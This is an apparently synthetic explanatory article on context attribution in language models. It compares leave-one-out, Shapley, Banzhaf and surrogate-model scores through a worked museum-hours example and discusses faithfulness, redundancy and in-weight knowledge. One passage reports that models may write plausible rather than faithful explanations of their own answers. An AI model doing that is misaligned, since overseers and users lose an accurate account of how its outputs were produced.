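# What It Means for an Input to Matter to a Model's Output: Contributive Attribution and Its Alternatives

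## Five questions behind the word "important"

In the study of language models, attribution means tracing a model's output back to the inputs behind it. This is often needed when a search tool fetches pages for a user's question and the model answers from the question and the pages. The user may want to know which pages mattered. Researchers have built many procedures that score each page, and they commonly present the score as the page's importance. But "important" has several meanings, and a page can be important in one sense and irrelevant in another.

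### From a probability to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The context is the text that the model receives along with the question, such as retrieved documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write C for the context, Q for the question and R for a response with tokens r₁ to rₙ. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in place:

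$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. For long responses the product shrinks towards zero, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, the sum is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22, or −1.02.

This formula is useful for attribution because the response can stay fixed while the context varies. An engineer can take a response the model has already produced, change the context, and compute the response's new probability without generating any text. If the probability drops, the change removed something that had made those exact words likely. In a long response, the engineer can do this for a single sentence, keeping the earlier part of the response in place.

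Someone has to divide the context into sources before scoring them. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word; Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that retrieved documents have natural boundaries, while other kinds of context have none, so the task designer must mark the pieces. Sources can also be training examples from outside the context.

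An attribution method is a function that takes a list of sources and returns one score for each. This definition doesn't specify what a score means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put "importance" in quotation marks when they state the definition, and only afterwards say which kind they mean.

### Five sources and one answer

Take an invented case. A model receives the question "When does the museum close on Fridays?" together with five sources:

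- Source 1: "The museum closes at 9 pm on Fridays."
- Source 2: "Friday opening hours: 10 am to 9 pm."
- Source 3: "On Fridays the museum shuts its doors at 9 pm."
- Source 4: "Write all times of day in words, not figures."
- Source 5: "Friday evenings at the museum are popular."

The model's response is "At nine in the evening". Which of the sources were important to it?

One way to find out is to remove a source and see what changes. If Source 1 is deleted, Sources 2 and 3 still give the closing time, so the response should be about as probable as before. Deleting only Source 2 or only Source 3 should make equally little difference, and deleting Source 5 should make none. But without Source 4, nothing in the context discourages figures, so "9 pm" becomes the natural answer and the probability of "At nine in the evening" falls. By this standard, the only source important to the exact wording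 is Source 4, an instruction about style. Someone who cares only about the hour would count "9 pm" as the same answer, so for them no single deletion would change anything.

A fact-checker would instead ask whether a source supports the answer. Sources 1, 2 and 3 each fully support it. Source 4 contains no information about the museum, and Source 5 is compatible with closing at nine, ten or midnight. This selection is almost the reverse of the one obtained by deletion. The check also doesn't require access to the model, because support is a relation between two texts. Worledge and colleagues observe that the supporting sources would be the same if a different model had produced the same output.

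One can also alter a source very slightly, rather than delete it, and ask how sensitive the output is to the change. Inside the model every token is a list of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which the probability of the response changes as those numbers change. This rate can be high even for a source whose deletion has no effect. Suppose the model drew the hour mainly from Source 1. Shifting the numbers for its "9" slightly towards those for "8" could then make "nine" less probable, because Source 1 would begin to conflict with the other two sources. Deleting Source 1 creates no such conflict. The output might therefore be most sensitive to Source 1, but that depends on the model, and nobody could tell from the five texts.

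The same is true of attention. In most current language models, the attention mechanism computes weights for each token over the earlier tokens and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. An engineer can read the weights directly, but a large weight doesn't establish that the model used a source, because it describes only one stage of the computation and later stages may discard the information. Source 5, for example, shares the words "Friday" and "museum" with the question, so it could receive considerable weight and still have no bearing on the closing time.

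Resemblance, like support, can be judged from the texts alone. The response contains the word "evening", and among the five sources only Source 5 has anything like it; the first three give the time in figures. A count of shared content words would rank Source 5 first, although it doesn't help anyone who wants to know when the museum closes. A measure of similarity in meaning would probably favour Sources 1 to 3, so the result depends on the measure. In practice, people often use resemblance as a substitute for support. Worledge and colleagues describe a question-answering system from 2022 that ranks paragraphs from the top twenty search results by their similarity to the question, without comparing them with the answer.

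Researchers still tend to treat several of these quantities as rival estimates of the same thing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their own method with scores from deleting each source in turn, from attention weights, and from the size of the gradient (the rate of change described above). They ranked the four by how well each predicted the effect of removing sources, a criterion they had chosen beforehand. A researcher who wanted scores to show support would have no reason to accept that ranking.

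### "Contributive" and "corroborative"

Two of the five questions have established names. Worledge and colleagues found that two fields used the word "attribution" for different techniques. In natural language processing, it meant finding a source that supports the output, as a citation does. In machine learning, it meant finding the training examples that had strongly influenced the model to produce the output. Worledge and colleagues named the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. Their definition of contributive attribution covers only training examples and is based on a comparison with a model trained without the example in question.

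Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both terms to sources in the model's context, where removing a source takes one more run of the model instead of retraining. They use contributive attribution to mean identifying the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, and corroborative attribution to mean identifying those that support or imply it. To show the difference, they describe a model that misinterprets a fact in the context and produces a false statement. Nothing in the context supports the statement, so a corroborative method may find no source, but a contributive method would identify the misread fact, which is what someone correcting the error needs.

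The opposite can also happen. If the museum is famous, the model may have learned its opening hours in training. Sources 1 to 3 would then support the answer while contributing almost nothing to its content, and the hour would probably stay the same if all three were removed. What a model learned in training and can produce without the context is its in-weight knowledge, named after the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Researchers more often call it parametric knowledge.

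Statisticians met a similar ambiguity long before language models, in regression, where a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. *Concepts of relative importance* (Kruskal, 1984) reviews several ways of understanding the relative importance of causes. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) describes three kinds of importance that Achen distinguished in 1982: the effect of a one-unit change in a variable, which is close to sensitivity; the variable's contribution to the average level of the outcome (its weight times its mean), which is closer to the effect of removal; and its share in the spread of the outcome. Kruskal later advocated averaging what a variable adds over all the orders in which variables could enter the model. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) credits this idea to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold and identifies it with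 the Shapley value from game theory. In an earlier article, Grömping noted that the question has a simple and unique answer when the variables are uncorrelated, but that in observational data they rarely are. Sources 1 to 3 are like correlated variables because they repeat one another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The five questions concern the sources, but the attribution itself can also be judged, by its plausibility or its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the museum example, most readers would accept a display that highlighted Sources 1 to 3 and be puzzled by one that highlighted only Source 4, but neither reaction is evidence about how the model reached its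 output.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to illustrate the danger of confusing the two. The judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case of all. An obviously poor one would at least have put the judge on guard.

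They conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People's approval therefore measures plausibility. They also conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human labels for the right answer or the right evidence, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well. If the museum model had responded "At eight in the evening", no source would have supported it, but something would still have produced the error.

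Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is little evidence that it identifies the words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though the system chose the highlights without regard to which words the model had used.

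Support is also different from plausibility, though the two are easily confused. Source 2 can support the answer even if a highlight on it doesn't convince a reader, because support depends on the source's content and plausibility depends on the reader's expectations. Readers presumably expect a model to draw on the sources that support its answer, and to that extent a test based on their approval will favour methods that find support.

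Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition in the literature, but they identified three assumptions behind the various tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning about them is similar. The third is that parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which justifies presenting an explanation as highlights and testing it by erasing the highlighted parts. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and the last one fails in the museum example, where Source 1's contribution depends on whether Sources 2 and 3 are present.

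They also doubt that any method will be completely faithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a critic can always look for those inputs. They propose that researchers instead measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that there is no agreed metric for faithfulness. The paper deals with the explanations that language models write for their own answers, such as a sentence naming the source behind a claim, and argues that current models favour plausibility in them. One possible reason it gives is that developers train models on human preferences, which may conflict with faithful explanation. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating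 faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers have only indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

Part of the difficulty is that "what the model relied on" is ambiguous. In the museum example, it could mean the source whose deletion lowers the probability of the response, in which case a method that ranks Source 4 first could be faithful. It could also mean the source where a slight change lowers that probability fastest, and then a method that ranks Source 1 first could be faithful.

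## Contribution: what changes when a source is removed

A contributive score rests on ablation, that is, on running the model again with one or more sources excluded. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep track of the exclusions with a list v that has one entry per source, 1 if the source stays and 0 if it goes. In the museum example, v = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) describes the context without Source 4, the instruction to write times in words. If ABLATE(C, v) stands for the context that remains, the quantity to study is

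$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

This is the probability of the original response R when the model has the question and only the sources marked 1.

Five sources allow 2⁵ = 32 contexts, so f has 32 values. With 98 sources it would have about 3 × 10²⁹. Every contributive method therefore reduces f to one score per source. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a large family of such methods by three choices: how the method removes an input, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and ContextCite's surrogate model can all delete the same text and track the same probability, but they give different scores because they summarise f differently.

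### The scale of an effect

Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert f(v) to a logit before fitting anything to it. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 have logits of about −3, exactly 0 and about 3. Logits suit a method that predicts by adding up effects because they have no limits, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

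Suppose that the museum model's logit, g(v), followed this formula:

$$g(v) = -3 + 6 \cdot \max(v_1, v_2, v_3) + v_4$$

The maximum is 1 if the context contains at least one of Sources 1 to 3, and 0 if it contains none. Without any sources the logit is −3, so "At nine in the evening" has a probability of about 0.05. One statement of the closing time adds 6, and further statements add nothing. The style instruction, Source 4, adds 1, and Source 5 has no effect. With all five sources the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short, and they make Source 4 rather weak. If a model really switched to "9 pm" without the instruction, the logit would fall by much more than 1.

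The scores depend on whether they are measured in logits or log-probabilities. Deleting Source 4 lowers the logit by 1 whatever else the context contains. The same deletion lowers the log-probability by 0.03 if the closing time is present (the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.95) and by 0.92 if it is missing (from 0.12 to 0.05). Someone who looked only at log-probabilities could conclude that the instruction works better without the facts. The choice of scale matters less for long responses, because their probabilities are tiny, which makes 1 − p close to 1 and the logit almost equal to the log-probability.

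When a response has several sentences, f can refer to just one of them. If the sentence consists of tokens rᵢ to rⱼ, its probability under an ablation is

$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

The earlier part of the response stays in the model's input, even if the ablation has removed the sources behind it. This lets one set of ablations serve every sentence, but it can hide a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", where the year comes from the context. Deleting that part of the context makes the first sentence less probable but may barely affect the second, because the model can still work out the age from the first. The age would then appear to have no source, although it depends on the context through the first sentence.

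### One source at a time

The simplest summary of f uses only the full context and the contexts that lack a single source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

where C ∖ {sᵢ} is the context without that source. A positive score means that the response becomes less probable when the source is gone.

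On the logit scale, the leave-one-out scores in the museum example are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Sources 1 to 3 each score 0 because they repeat one another. Yet removing all three lowers the value by 6, six times as much as removing Source 4. An engineer who used these scores to shorten the context might delete every statement of the closing time and keep the note about style.

The same thing happens outside question answering. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three language-model agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them would have earned all 14 points alone, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while an equal split would give each about 4.67. The paper excludes such cases from its standard evaluation on the grounds that they would mostly expose a limitation of leave-one-out. Excluding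 them is reasonable in a designed experiment but harder to defend for retrieved documents, because a search for something like a museum's opening hours will often return several pages that give them.

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose one source describes the museum's hours as "the same as the library's" and another gives the library's closing time. If the model gains 6 only when it has both sources, deleting either one loses that 6, and the two scores add up to 12. Each score is correct for a single deletion, but their sum doesn't measure the effect of removing several sources at once.

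### Averages over many contexts

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with redundancy by averaging what a source adds over all the orders in which the sources could arrive. In the museum example, Source 1 adds 6 if it arrives before Sources 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. It comes first among the three in a third of all orders, so its score is 2. The same holds for Sources 2 and 3. Source 4 always adds 1 and Source 5 always adds 0, so the Shapley values are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0.

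The usual formula replaces orders with subsets. For n sources, with S ranging over the subsets that do not contain source i:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S) \right]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of adding source i to the subset S. The factor in front of it divides the weight equally among the subset sizes, then equally among the subsets of each size.

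*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes scores that a search company could use to decide how to pay publishers. It uses the Shapley value because that is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total value of the context, which in the example is 7, the distance from −3 to 4. Two sources that always have the same effect must get the same score. A source that never has any effect must get zero. If the value is the sum of two parts, each source's score must be the sum of its scores for those parts. Leave-one-out fails the first condition because its scores in the example add up to 1 instead of 7.

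For a maximum like the one in the formula for g, Patel and colleagues give a convenient way to find the shares. Each source covers a line from 0 to the value it would have alone, and sources that cover the same stretch split it equally. If Source 3 were vaguer and worth only 3 by itself, all three sources would share the stretch from 0 to 3 and get 1 each. Sources 1 and 2 would share the rest, for totals of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.

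Patel and colleagues, however, compute Shapley values that divide credit for support, not the effects of ablations. Their method has a language model break the answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point, and it never reruns the model that wrote the answer. A Shapley value is contributive when it divides a quantity measured by ablation, such as the response's probability when sources are removed.

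The ContextCite method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues also draws on many ablations, but summarises them with a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts what the language model would do. It proceeds as follows:

1. Keep or drop each source with probability one half, independently of the others.
2. Run the language model on the remaining context and record the logit of the original response.
3. Repeat until there are enough ablations, for instance 32.
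4. Fit a linear model, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, that predicts the logit from the list of sources kept.
5. Use each weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

The fit uses LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica comes with a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations are enough for the fit. Two of the sentences appear to account for nearly all of the response, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

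An ordinary regression needs at least as many measurements as unknown weights. ContextCite can use fewer if most weights are zero. The number of ablations it needs then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only logarithmically with the total number of sources. To check that relevant sources are few, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sources one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a sentence's probability by a factor of two or more, and the counts were small. But this method has the same weakness as leave-one-out, and would count none of Sources 1 to 3 as relevant.

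If such a fit for the museum example uses all 32 possible ablations and no penalty, each weight is the average logit with the source present minus the average with it absent. With Source 1 present, the closing time is always available. With Source 1 absent, it is available in three quarters of the contexts, since only a quarter lack both Source 2 and Source 3. Source 1's weight is therefore a quarter of 6, or 1.5. The penalty setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would lower each nonzero weight by only 0.04 here, but using a random sample of ablations would add some error.

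| Method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit, no penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The three methods agree on Sources 4 and 5, whose effects don't depend on the rest of the context, but differ on Sources 1 to 3 because they compare different pairs of contexts. Leave-one-out compares the full context with one that lacks a single source. The other two methods average over contexts that lack more sources, and weight those contexts differently.

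Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that an unpenalised linear fit over all subsets returns the Banzhaf values. These are another set of scores from game theory, and they average a source's effect with equal weight on every subset of the other sources. Source 1 has 16 such subsets and has an effect of 6 in four of them: the empty set, Source 4 alone, Source 5 alone, and Sources 4 and 5 together. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 4/16 of 6, or 1.5. The Shapley formula gives the empty set a weight of 1/5, the two single sources 1/20 each, and the pair 1/30. These weights add up to 1/3, so Source 1's Shapley value is 2.

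A linear fit can also return Shapley values if it weights some ablations more than others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out the necessary weights and called the method Kernel SHAP. With five sources, a context that keeps one or four sources gets a weight of 0.2, and a context that keeps two or three gets 0.067. The empty and full contexts get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the true values for both and makes the scores add up to the total. Without this constraint, a fit with equal weights in the museum example predicts a logit of 5.5 for the full context, where the true value is 4.

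*Data Banzhaf* (2022) still gives a reason to use equal weights. It shows that Banzhaf values are the scores in this family most robust to noise in the measured values, because an error can distort a score most where the weights are highest. This robustness matters most when each measurement requires training a new model, because training is partly random and the results are much noisier than the probability of a fixed response.

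Neither average predicts the effect of every deletion correctly. The linear fit predicts a loss of 1.5 for removing Source 1, when the actual loss is zero, and a loss of 4.5 for removing Sources 1 to 3, when the actual loss is 6. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, and the formula for g shows how large the error can be. If ten sources gave the closing time instead of three, each would have a Shapley value of 0.6 but a weight of only about 0.01 in the linear fit. The ten weights would add up to 0.12, although removing all ten sources would still cause a loss of 6. A random ablation removes all ten only once in 1,024 times, so a set of 32 ablations has about a 3 per cent chance of including such a case and would very likely provide no evidence that the closing time mattered.

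Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations and checking how well the surrogate model predicts them. This check would probably miss the failure, since ablations drawn in the same way would also leave at least one of the ten sources in place. A more reliable test is to group the sources that repeat a fact and remove them together, but someone first has to notice that they repeat it.

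### When several causes are each enough

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough. For example, two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. On this test neither soldier caused the death, since the prisoner would have died anyway. Leave-one-out applies the same test to sources, so it gives the similarly odd result that no source contributed to the closing time.

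In 1973, David Lewis proposed an influential analysis of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. He set aside symmetrical cases of this kind because he had no firm opinion about them against which to test a theory. People who score sources cannot set these cases aside so easily, but they can distinguish between necessary and sufficient sources, both of which might be called causes. A source is necessary if the output fails when only that source is removed, and sufficient if the output succeeds with that source alone.

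In the museum example, Sources 1, 2 and 3 are each sufficient, because any one of them raises the probability of the response from 0.05 to 0.95, but none is necessary. When two sources work only in combination, like the note about the library and the library's closing time, each is necessary but not sufficient. Leave-one-out measures how necessary each source is. We can similarly measure how sufficient each source is by adding it to an empty context and recording the gain, which for the museum gives 6, 6, 6, 1 and 0. Both measures have precedents in the survey by Covert and colleagues, which includes methods that remove one input from the full set and methods that include one input by itself.

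Source 4 has the highest leave-one-out score, but the response still has a probability of 0.95 without it, so the source is hardly necessary in the ordinary sense. If success means a probability of at least 0.97, however, Source 4 becomes necessary, because no context reaches that level without it. Any yes-or-no statement about causes therefore depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. A numerical score expresses degree without a threshold, but the problem returns if a reader takes the highest-scoring source to be "the cause".

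In the 1980s, the legal theorist Richard Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop a test of causation that handles the firing squad case. Under this test, something is a cause if some set of actual conditions is sufficient for the result with it but not without it. Each soldier counts as a cause, because one soldier's shot is sufficient when the other's is left out of the set. Sources 1 to 3 pass for the same reason, and Source 5 fails because it adds nothing to any set. The Shapley value and the linear fit similarly give a source credit for the contexts in which it makes a difference, even if the actual context is not one of them.

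But no summary of f can resolve another kind of case. Suppose that the model took the hour from Source 1 and would have used Source 2 or 3 only if Source 1 had been missing. Philosophers call this preemption. If one assassin shoots the victim while a second stands by in case the first misses, most people would say that only the first caused the death. Ablations would give the same results as before, because any of the three sources is still enough to produce the response, so every method in the table would still score the sources equally. To find out that the model used Source 1, we would have to examine what happens inside it when all the sources are present.

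### The cost of running the model again

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model with the full context and one more for each source, so a context split into 98 sentences takes 99 runs. Exact Shapley values need a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n sources, which is infeasible for long contexts, so people estimate them from a sample of subsets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for pruning context, and concludes that leave-one-out is reasonable when computation is limited, but not when accuracy and robustness matter more. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using earlier results to choose the next ablation.

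Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's AttriBoT combines several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. The first is to store and reuse earlier computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the computation for the first forty-nine. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast, with nearly the same results.

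The second method scores whole paragraphs by deleting them, keeps those with the highest scores, and then deletes single sentences within the shortened context. It assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is about equal to the summed effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this assumption on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the paragraph effects and the summed sentence effects had a correlation of 0.97.

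The assumption fails in the museum example. If Sources 1 to 3 formed a paragraph, their separate scores would add up to 0, but the paragraph's score would be 6. The high correlation suggests that such paragraphs are uncommon in HotpotQA, where each fact may appear only once. It is weaker evidence about web search, where repetition is common. Shortening the context can also change the scores. If Sources 1 to 3 were in different paragraphs and only the paragraph with Source 1 survived the first round, Source 1's leave-one-out score would rise from 0 in the full context to 6 in the shortened one.

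A third way to save computation is to use a smaller model in place of the large one for scoring. The large model still writes the answer, and the small one computes how probable that answer is under each ablation. The 70-billion-parameter model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model can also filter the sources, so that the large model scores only the most promising ones. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that the ten sources ranked highest by the 8-billion-parameter model included 85 per cent of the sources with unusually high scores in the large model.

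Combining such methods made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and the results were closer to the exact leave-one-out scores than those of the earlier methods compared. An approximation of leave-one-out should be judged by how close it comes to the exact scores, but even a perfect one would give Sources 1 to 3 a score of zero.

The evidence for AttriBoT's accuracy comes from tests on particular models and datasets. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead offer a guarantee, which holds if the model is "stable" in a technical sense. They first make deletion gradual by giving each source i a number wᵢ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and reducing the attention the model can give the source as wᵢ rises. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function φ(w), which they can expand around the full context as a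 Taylor series with a constant, a slope for each source, curvature terms, and so on.

The slopes are cheap to compute, but they describe only very small changes, and deleting a source is a large one. The later terms correct for this. Unfortunately they are numerous, since the terms of degree r form a table T⁽ʳ⁾ with nʳ entries. Stability means that the tables shrink quickly as the degree rises:

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

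The left side is the overall size of the table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and α is a function that should not grow with the length of the context. If the condition holds, the program can ignore all but the first few degrees, which it estimates by changing all the sources at once in a random direction and recording how the slopes respond. Each measurement contributes to the estimates for every source. Where the estimates look least certain, the program deletes the source and computes the score exactly.

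Liaw and colleagues prove that, for a stable model, the number of calls needed to estimate all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε is at most of the order of

$$\min\left\{n, \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

with a fixed probability of success. Beyond a certain length, adding more sources therefore requires no more calls. They also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of call can do better by more than a constant factor. A call here is more expensive than an ordinary run of the model, because it includes the slopes and their higher derivatives. A halving of the permitted error also roughly doubles the number of calls, so the advantage over deleting every source is greatest for long contexts and modest accuracy.

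Whether language models are stable in this sense has to be tested, and there is little evidence so far. Liaw and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with one question about a heat-sensitive coating and twelve short passages as context. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. The estimated size of the tables fell over the first four degrees, as stability requires, but the definition covers all degrees and the test covered one prompt. The program also computed the seventh passage's score exactly and used random measurements only for the eleven irrelevant passages, so the test did not show how well random measurements capture the effect of a passage that matters. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that for twelve passages it may be faster to delete each one in turn.

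## When removal misleads

Even an exact removal score near zero doesn't establish that a source is irrelevant, and a high score doesn't establish that the model took a fact from it. One reason, described in the previous section, is that several sources may repeat the same fact. A model's memory can have a similar effect, and it is harder to deal with because ablating the context can't delete it.

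### What the model already knows

Suppose that the museum is famous and the model learned its Friday closing time in training. In the formula for the logit g, this in-weight knowledge acts like another statement of the closing time that is always present:

$$g(v) = -3 + 6 \cdot \max(1, v_1, v_2, v_3) + v_4 = 3 + v_4$$

Sources 1 to 3 no longer make a difference in any context, so leave-one-out, the linear fit and the Shapley value all give them zero. Only Source 4, the style instruction, gets a positive score. Averaging over many contexts helped with repeated sources because some of those contexts lacked the other copies, but it doesn't help here because the copy in the model's weights is present whatever the context.

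If the model already knows part of the answer, the sources' scores shrink but don't drop to zero. For example, if the model's memory accounts for 4 of the 6 points, only 2 are left for the three sources, and each source's Shapley value falls from 2 to 0.67. The same passage can therefore get different scores for the same answer with two different models, or with two versions of one model.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) illustrates the problem with the documentation of pandas, a Python library for working with tables. A passage in the context correctly states that programmers can use `df.append()` in pandas 1.x, which supports the model's answer. If the model already learned this fact in training, a removal method may give the passage a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then discard the text a user needs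 to check the answer.

The pandas case is only an illustration. In their experiment, Trinh and colleagues controlled what three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) knew by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on some of a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had held back. Without any context, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and that of Qwen3 8B from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent, so the models had evidently learned a good deal.

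Of the four attribution methods tested, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM score passages by the probability of the response when parts of the context are removed. Their scores shifted downwards after fine-tuning. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context, and the distribution of its scores changed only slightly.

The rankings changed for all four methods. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement by counting the passages two rankings share in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, giving each count half the weight of the one before. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3 on average. The rankings before and after fine-tuning scored between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the method and the model, so the lowest scores were only slightly above chance.

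Some of this change may be unrelated to the knowledge in the passages. Fine-tuning alters a model in many ways, and the paper reports no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text. The ranking of the passages is also less meaningful once their scores are close to zero, because tiny differences determine it.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate knowledge in the context from knowledge in the weights. They reasoned that a relevant passage with a low score must repeat something the model already knows, and converted each method's scores into labels on that basis. With AttriBoT, for example, they labelled a passage as contributing through the context if it received at least an equal share of the total positive score, and as covered by the weights otherwise. The best combination of method and model was correct 52 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per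 cent.

This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. The correct labels recorded whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts, not whether the model needed it. The test also included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context. The model therefore needed neither the held-back passages nor the familiar ones, so a perfectly accurate removal score might have been near zero for both. The experiment does show that nobody should use a removal score to tell where the model's knowledge came from.

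Trinh and colleagues conclude more broadly that the methods give "unfaithful attribution" when the model already has the knowledge. They expect a contributing passage to keep its score after the model has learned the same facts. But a score near zero correctly measures what removal would change, since the answer would be about as probable without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend this result. When a model draws a statement from its training, they want the method to attribute the statement to no part of the context. The score is wrong if someone reads it as a measure of support, meaning whether the passage bears on the answer.

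A score near zero also doesn't establish that the model answered from memory. The model may have copied the hour from Source 1 and relied on memory only when that source was removed. Memory would then be a backup, like the second assassin.

The precaution that takes the least compute is to run the model once without any sources. If the original response is still probable, as it would be in the example with a logit of 3, low scores for the individual sources are not evidence that those sources are irrelevant. But this run doesn't show which sources support the answer, so someone still has to compare each source with the answer.

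An engineer could also change the closing time to 8 pm in all three sources and see whether the model's answer changes to match. This takes one more run and some editing. But the edit creates a conflict between the context and the model's memory, so the test shows which one the model follows when they disagree, which may not be the one it used originally.

A third option is to compute the scores with a model that lacks the knowledge. Trinh and colleagues do this in part of their evaluation, using the models from before fine-tuning. Outside an experiment, such a model may not exist. Even if it does, its scores reflect how it uses the passages, and the model that has the knowledge may rely on them much less.

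### Deleting, masking and replacing

So far, removing a source has meant deleting its text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as a design choice and note that they could have used a placeholder instead. A program can also keep the text but prevent the model from attending to it, or replace it with other text. Each choice produces a different input, so the same source can have several removal scores.

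Most machine-learning models outside language need a fixed number of input values, so researchers cannot delete an input. They have invented many substitutes for deletion. *Explaining by Removing* requires that a substitute leave the model's ordinary prediction unchanged when every input is present, and that the prediction not depend on what any removed inputs contained. Blurring part of a photograph fails the second condition, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible. Replacing a source with a paraphrase would fail it too, because the paraphrase keeps the source's content.

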